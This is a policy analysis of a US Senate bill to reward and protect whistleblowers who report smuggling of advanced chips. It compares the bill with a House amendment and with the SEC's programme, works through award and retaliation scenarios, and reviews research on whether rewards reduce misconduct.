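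The U.S. Senate version of the bill set no minimum fine for an award, either when its sponsors introduced it or when it passed. A House version from June 2026 pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. An $800,000 fine could produce an award of $80,000 to $240,000 under the Senate's text but would produce none under the House's. IAPS describes the bill as having the $1 million threshold, which is wrong for the Senate version.

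The wording on seized goods could matter more than the threshold. The Senate's bill sets up a programme to reward information that leads to a fine or the forfeiture of property. But the clause on awards covers only information that leads to a fine, and calculates the award from the fine alone. If the government seizes a smuggler's servers and he pays no fine, the person who reported him would apparently get nothing.

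Criminal cases raise a similar problem. IAPS points out that the fund that pays the awards may not receive fines from Justice Department prosecutions, only civil penalties that BIS imposes. A whistleblower would therefore do best if BIS brought a civil case against a company that could pay.

### The award for a $390 million diversion

Suppose an employee with original information reports a diversion as large as the one in the Singapore case, about $390 million, and US export rules cover all of it. For large deals, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, so the maximum here would be $780 million.

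Actual fines can be much lower than the maximum. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million, about 14% of the maximum, for shipping about $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei without a licence. The same percentage of $780 million is about $106 million.

| Result | Fine collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid in full | $780 million | $78 million | $234 million |
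| Fine in the same proportion as Seagate's | $106 million | $10.6 million | $32 million |
| A small reseller can pay only $2 million | $2 million | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| The reseller has closed or has no money | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first row is very unlikely. Civil and criminal export penalties have totaled a median of $29 million a year since fiscal 2011, according to IAPS's figures, and $780 million is about 27 times that.

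The third row better describes someone at a small reseller. If she thinks BIS has a one in ten chance of ever collecting the $2 million, her expected award is between $20,000 and $60,000. That may be less than a year's pay, and she would probably wait years for it. She could easily value such an uncertain reward less than a reliable right to keep her job.

The calculation also gives her a reason to look for a richer defendant. If her documents show that the reseller's supplier ignored obvious warning signs, BIS might be able to fine the supplier. This incentive could be useful, because large suppliers are well placed to stop diversion, but it could also tempt her to exaggerate what the supplier knew.

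### The retaliation clause in the Senate's text

The second half of the U.S. Senate bill would forbid employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing a whistleblower for reporting a violation or helping an investigation. It would not protect people who knowingly report false information. An employee who wins a retaliation case would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and her legal costs.

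She could sue in federal court without first complaining to the Labor Department, so she would not have to meet the 180-day deadline that applies under Sarbanes-Oxley. She would have six years from the retaliation, or three years from when she learned the relevant facts, with a limit of ten years.

The bill prohibits retaliation "because of" a report and does not mention the contributing-factor test. The Supreme Court has usually read "because of" in employment laws as requiring but-for cause, which is harder to prove. On that reading, the engineer in the earlier example, who had missed two deadlines, could lose. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill also does not override arbitration clauses.

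A bigger problem is that a court probably wouldn't protect employees who have told only their boss. The bill lists reporting to an employer among the protected acts, but it protects only a "whistleblower", defined as someone who has given information to the Commerce Department. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that a similar definition in Dodd-Frank left internal reports unprotected. The shipping clerk in Texas who emailed her boss would still have no claim, unless she had also sent her information to BIS before he fired her.

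Foreigners can collect awards under the bill, but people working abroad probably could not sue their employers for retaliation, because the retaliation clause does not mention employers or workplaces outside the United States. A salesperson in Malaysia who was fired for reporting her employer could argue that Congress meant to protect foreign staff, since the definition of "whistleblower" includes people who are not US citizens. That argument is weak because many non-citizens work in the United States.

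### The House version and the defence bill

The House companion to the U.S. Senate bill dates from November 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026. The Senate passed its own bill unanimously four weeks later, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds. Rounds, a Republican, sponsored the Senate bill with Mark Warner, a Democrat.

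In June, Representative Thomas Kean, the House sponsor, tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026) would fix several of the problems in the Senate's text.

| Subject | Senate bill, May 2026 | Kean's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | BIS may pay | BIS must pay |
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
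| Employee who told only her employer | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Company discloses the violation before the employee's tip | Her information may no longer be original | It can still count if she was the original source |
| Contracts that stop staff from contacting the department | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Violations before the law took effect | Not mentioned | Can earn an award if the report comes afterwards |
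| Cases by other agencies based on the same information | Not mentioned | BIS may pay an award |
| Money kept in the fund each year | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

Kean's threshold applies to the fine BIS imposes, not the amount it collects. If BIS fined a reseller $50 million and collected only $500,000, the whistleblower could still receive $50,000 to $150,000.

It is unclear whether the Act is in the final defence bill, which negotiators released on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the bill, none of which is the whistleblower programme. The measures would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track their chips, and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs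 as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a plan to add three export-control measures to the defence bill.

This suggests, but does not prove, that the Act was left out. The defence bill is more than 4,000 pages long, and the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a division called "Other Matters", so reporters could easily miss a short provision. If the Act is not in the defence bill, the House can still pass the Senate's bill separately before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

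### What the SEC has paid

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. The law requires the SEC to pay people who qualify, while the Senate's chip bill would not make payment mandatory. IAPS credits the SEC's programme with helping to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, and the SEC has received tips from over 130 countries. The table gives rounded figures from the SEC's annual reports.

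| Fiscal year | Tips received | Total awards | People paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,900 | $175 million | 39 |
| 2021 | 12,200 | $564 million | 108 |
| 2022 | 12,300 | $229 million | 103 |
| 2023 | 18,400 | $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | 25,000 | $255 million | 47 |

Total awards vary widely from year to year because a few cases dominate them. One person received $279 million in 2023, nearly half of that year's total. The number of people paid is a steadier measure, and it fell every year after 2021 while the number of tips doubled. Most awards go to people who sent their tips years earlier, so the fall may partly reflect the cases the SEC was bringing before the pandemic. These figures end in September 2024, before the SEC's leadership changed in 2025. The agency has a lot of discretion over the size and timing of awards.

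By then the SEC had received more than 100,000 tips since 2011 and paid 444 people. A well-documented report has better odds than these totals suggest, because many of the tips were worthless and some were still under investigation. Still, the great majority of people who contact the SEC never receive an award. If a BIS programme worked the same way, most people who reported a diversion would get only whatever protection the retaliation clause gave them.

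### Whether rewards reduce misconduct

In 2014 two British financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. They said there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. The evidence for rewards has become stronger since then, though most of it concerns fraud.

Before 2014, Dyck and colleagues studied 216 corporate frauds and found that employees revealed 41% of those in healthcare but only 14% of those in other industries. Rewards may explain some of this gap. Healthcare companies bill the government for much of their work, so their employees can often earn a reward under the False Claims Act. But healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways, which may also contribute.

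*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines the effects of appeals court rulings that strengthened the financial incentives to sue under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more whistleblower lawsuits. The government also investigated the cases for longer, and joined and settled larger shares of them. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

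*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards under the SEC's programme with companies that already faced similar rewards under state laws. Fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies. Researchers can only count detected fraud, and rewards should increase detection, so a fall in the count is fairly good evidence of deterrence. IAPS adds that other research found less insider trading and stronger compliance programmes, but it describes the SEC programme's effect on lawbreaking as "understudied".

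Whistleblowers also seem to help once a case is under way. Call, Martin, Sharp and colleagues (2018) found in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* that cases with a whistleblower brought larger penalties and longer prison sentences, and that regulators started proceedings sooner. This may be partly because whistleblowers come forward about the worst cases.

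These results may not fully apply to chip smuggling. A listed company that lies about its accounts usually has money, a US office and a reputation to protect, so the threat of a fine is real. A reseller set up recently to move one batch of servers may have none of these, so rewards would probably do more to deter server makers and large distributors than the people behind shell companies.

### What experiments add

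Experiments can separate the effect of money from the other reasons people report. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo had volunteers play employees who could report a lawbreaking manager at a cost to themselves. Rewards increased reporting substantially and did not weaken the effect of knowing that other people would judge the decision, which is evidence against the idea that payment drives out better motives. But when the public could not easily see the harm from the manager's fraud, knowing they would be judged made people less willing to report.

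Payment might matter more to someone reporting chip smuggling than to someone reporting an obvious danger. A warehouse worker can see a false label but not how buyers in China will use the chips, and her colleagues may think she has caused trouble over paperwork.

Feldman and Lobel (2010) found something similar in *The Incentives Matrix*, which surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical cases. A reward added little, and could even discourage reporting, when people considered the misconduct seriously wrong, but it mattered more when they were less troubled by it.

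Participants in these laboratory studies did not risk their real careers. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that, outside the laboratory, workers filed more safety complaints when their state raised unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduced the income these workers would lose if they were fired. Protecting people's income can therefore increase reporting, even when, as here, they cannot expect a reward.

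Large awards do not always make up for the damage to a career. The pharmaceutical whistleblowers whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed had won their False Claims Act cases and received a median of $3 million. Most still considered the money small compared with the time the case took and the harm to their careers.

### False tips and bypassed compliance teams

Critics of reward programmes worry that the money will attract false or exaggerated reports. The Senate's bill requires a sworn statement before any award, and BIS could ban people who repeatedly send reports it finds not credible. Making up a violation would also bring little profit, because BIS pays only from a fine it has collected.

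IAPS uses the same point to dismiss the idea that people might stage violations to earn rewards. The argument is convincing for invented cases, but less so for someone who discovers a real diversion and lets it grow because a larger fine means a larger award. BIS could reduce the award for late reporting, since timeliness is one of its criteria, but it would have to find out when the person first knew.

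Protection can attract false reports as well. *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which people made more truthful reports and more false ones when protection was easy to get, and participants playing prosecutors became less responsive to reports. The Senate's bill sets a low bar for protection, because it covers everyone except people who know their information is false. A higher bar would discourage some false reports, but also some honest reports from employees who have seen only part of a shipment's route.

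Another objection is that employees will skip the compliance department and go straight to BIS, so companies will lose the chance to fix problems early. IAPS replies that about three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to report internally. That is reassuring, but the SEC calculates such figures from insiders who received awards, who may differ from other people who sent tips.

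The SEC also encourages people to report internally first. Doing so can increase an award, and a whistleblower can still be paid if her company then reports itself. The chip bill that the U.S. Senate passed has neither provision. If an employee told her compliance office about a diversion, the company might quickly disclose it to BIS to earn a lower penalty. BIS would then already have the information from the company, so her own tip might not count as original. She would probably have no protection from retaliation either, because she had not contacted the Commerce Department.

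The critics' objection to the Senate's bill is reasonable, because an employee who understood the bill would tell BIS before her employer, or at least on the same day. Kean's amendment fixes most of this problem by protecting reports made only internally and letting the original source keep her claim to an award.

### Foreign companies, BIS's workload and its incentives

IAPS concedes that BIS will struggle to collect fines from small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, because BIS may need the foreign government's help and the reseller may not have the money. But IAPS argues that many of the companies that matter are large and have US offices, and that many foreign companies have US assets, customers or bank accounts. That supports having a programme, but it does not help the staff of small resellers, who often have the best evidence. BIS can also cut a foreign company off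 from US goods, which could hurt the company badly but brings in no fine from which to pay an award.

A reward programme could also give BIS more tips than it can handle. The agency had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025, and the bill would give it 60 days to assess each report. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 25,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2024. BIS could ban such people, but only after finding several of their reports not credible.

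IAPS argues that insiders would send better leads than BIS gets now, with documents and context that save investigators time. It also notes that BIS's funding rose by 23% for fiscal 2026 and that the agency plans to hire more agents. Call and colleagues found that cases with whistleblowers start sooner, which gives the argument some support. BIS would still have to pay for the programme's first months from its existing budget, since it would be reading new tips before any of them had led to fines.

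After that, an Export Compliance Accountability Fund would pay for awards and for running the programme. Its money would come from fines that BIS collects because of whistleblowers' reports. Under the Senate's bill, any money left at the end of the year would go to the Treasury, except for the estimated cost of outstanding awards. Export penalties have ranged from $2.4 million in one year to more than $1 billion in another, so the fund could take in plenty one year and very little the next. The $100 million reserve in Kean's amendment would make the programme more stable.

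Both versions would let BIS pay awards first and spend the rest of the money on export enforcement in general. An agency that keeps some of the fines it imposes has a reason to impose larger ones. IAPS recommends that BIS spend the fund only on awards and the programme's main tasks, so that it would gain little from an unjustified penalty.

Letting BIS spend the fund on general enforcement could also give it a reason to underpay whistleblowers, because smaller awards would leave more money for other work. On a $106 million fine, paying 10% instead of 30% would leave about $21 million more in the fund, equal to 11% of the agency's 2025 budget. This incentive is limited because BIS would have to spend the money before the Treasury took it at the end of the year. But BIS would also decide the size of the award, and the Senate's text would allow it to pay nothing.
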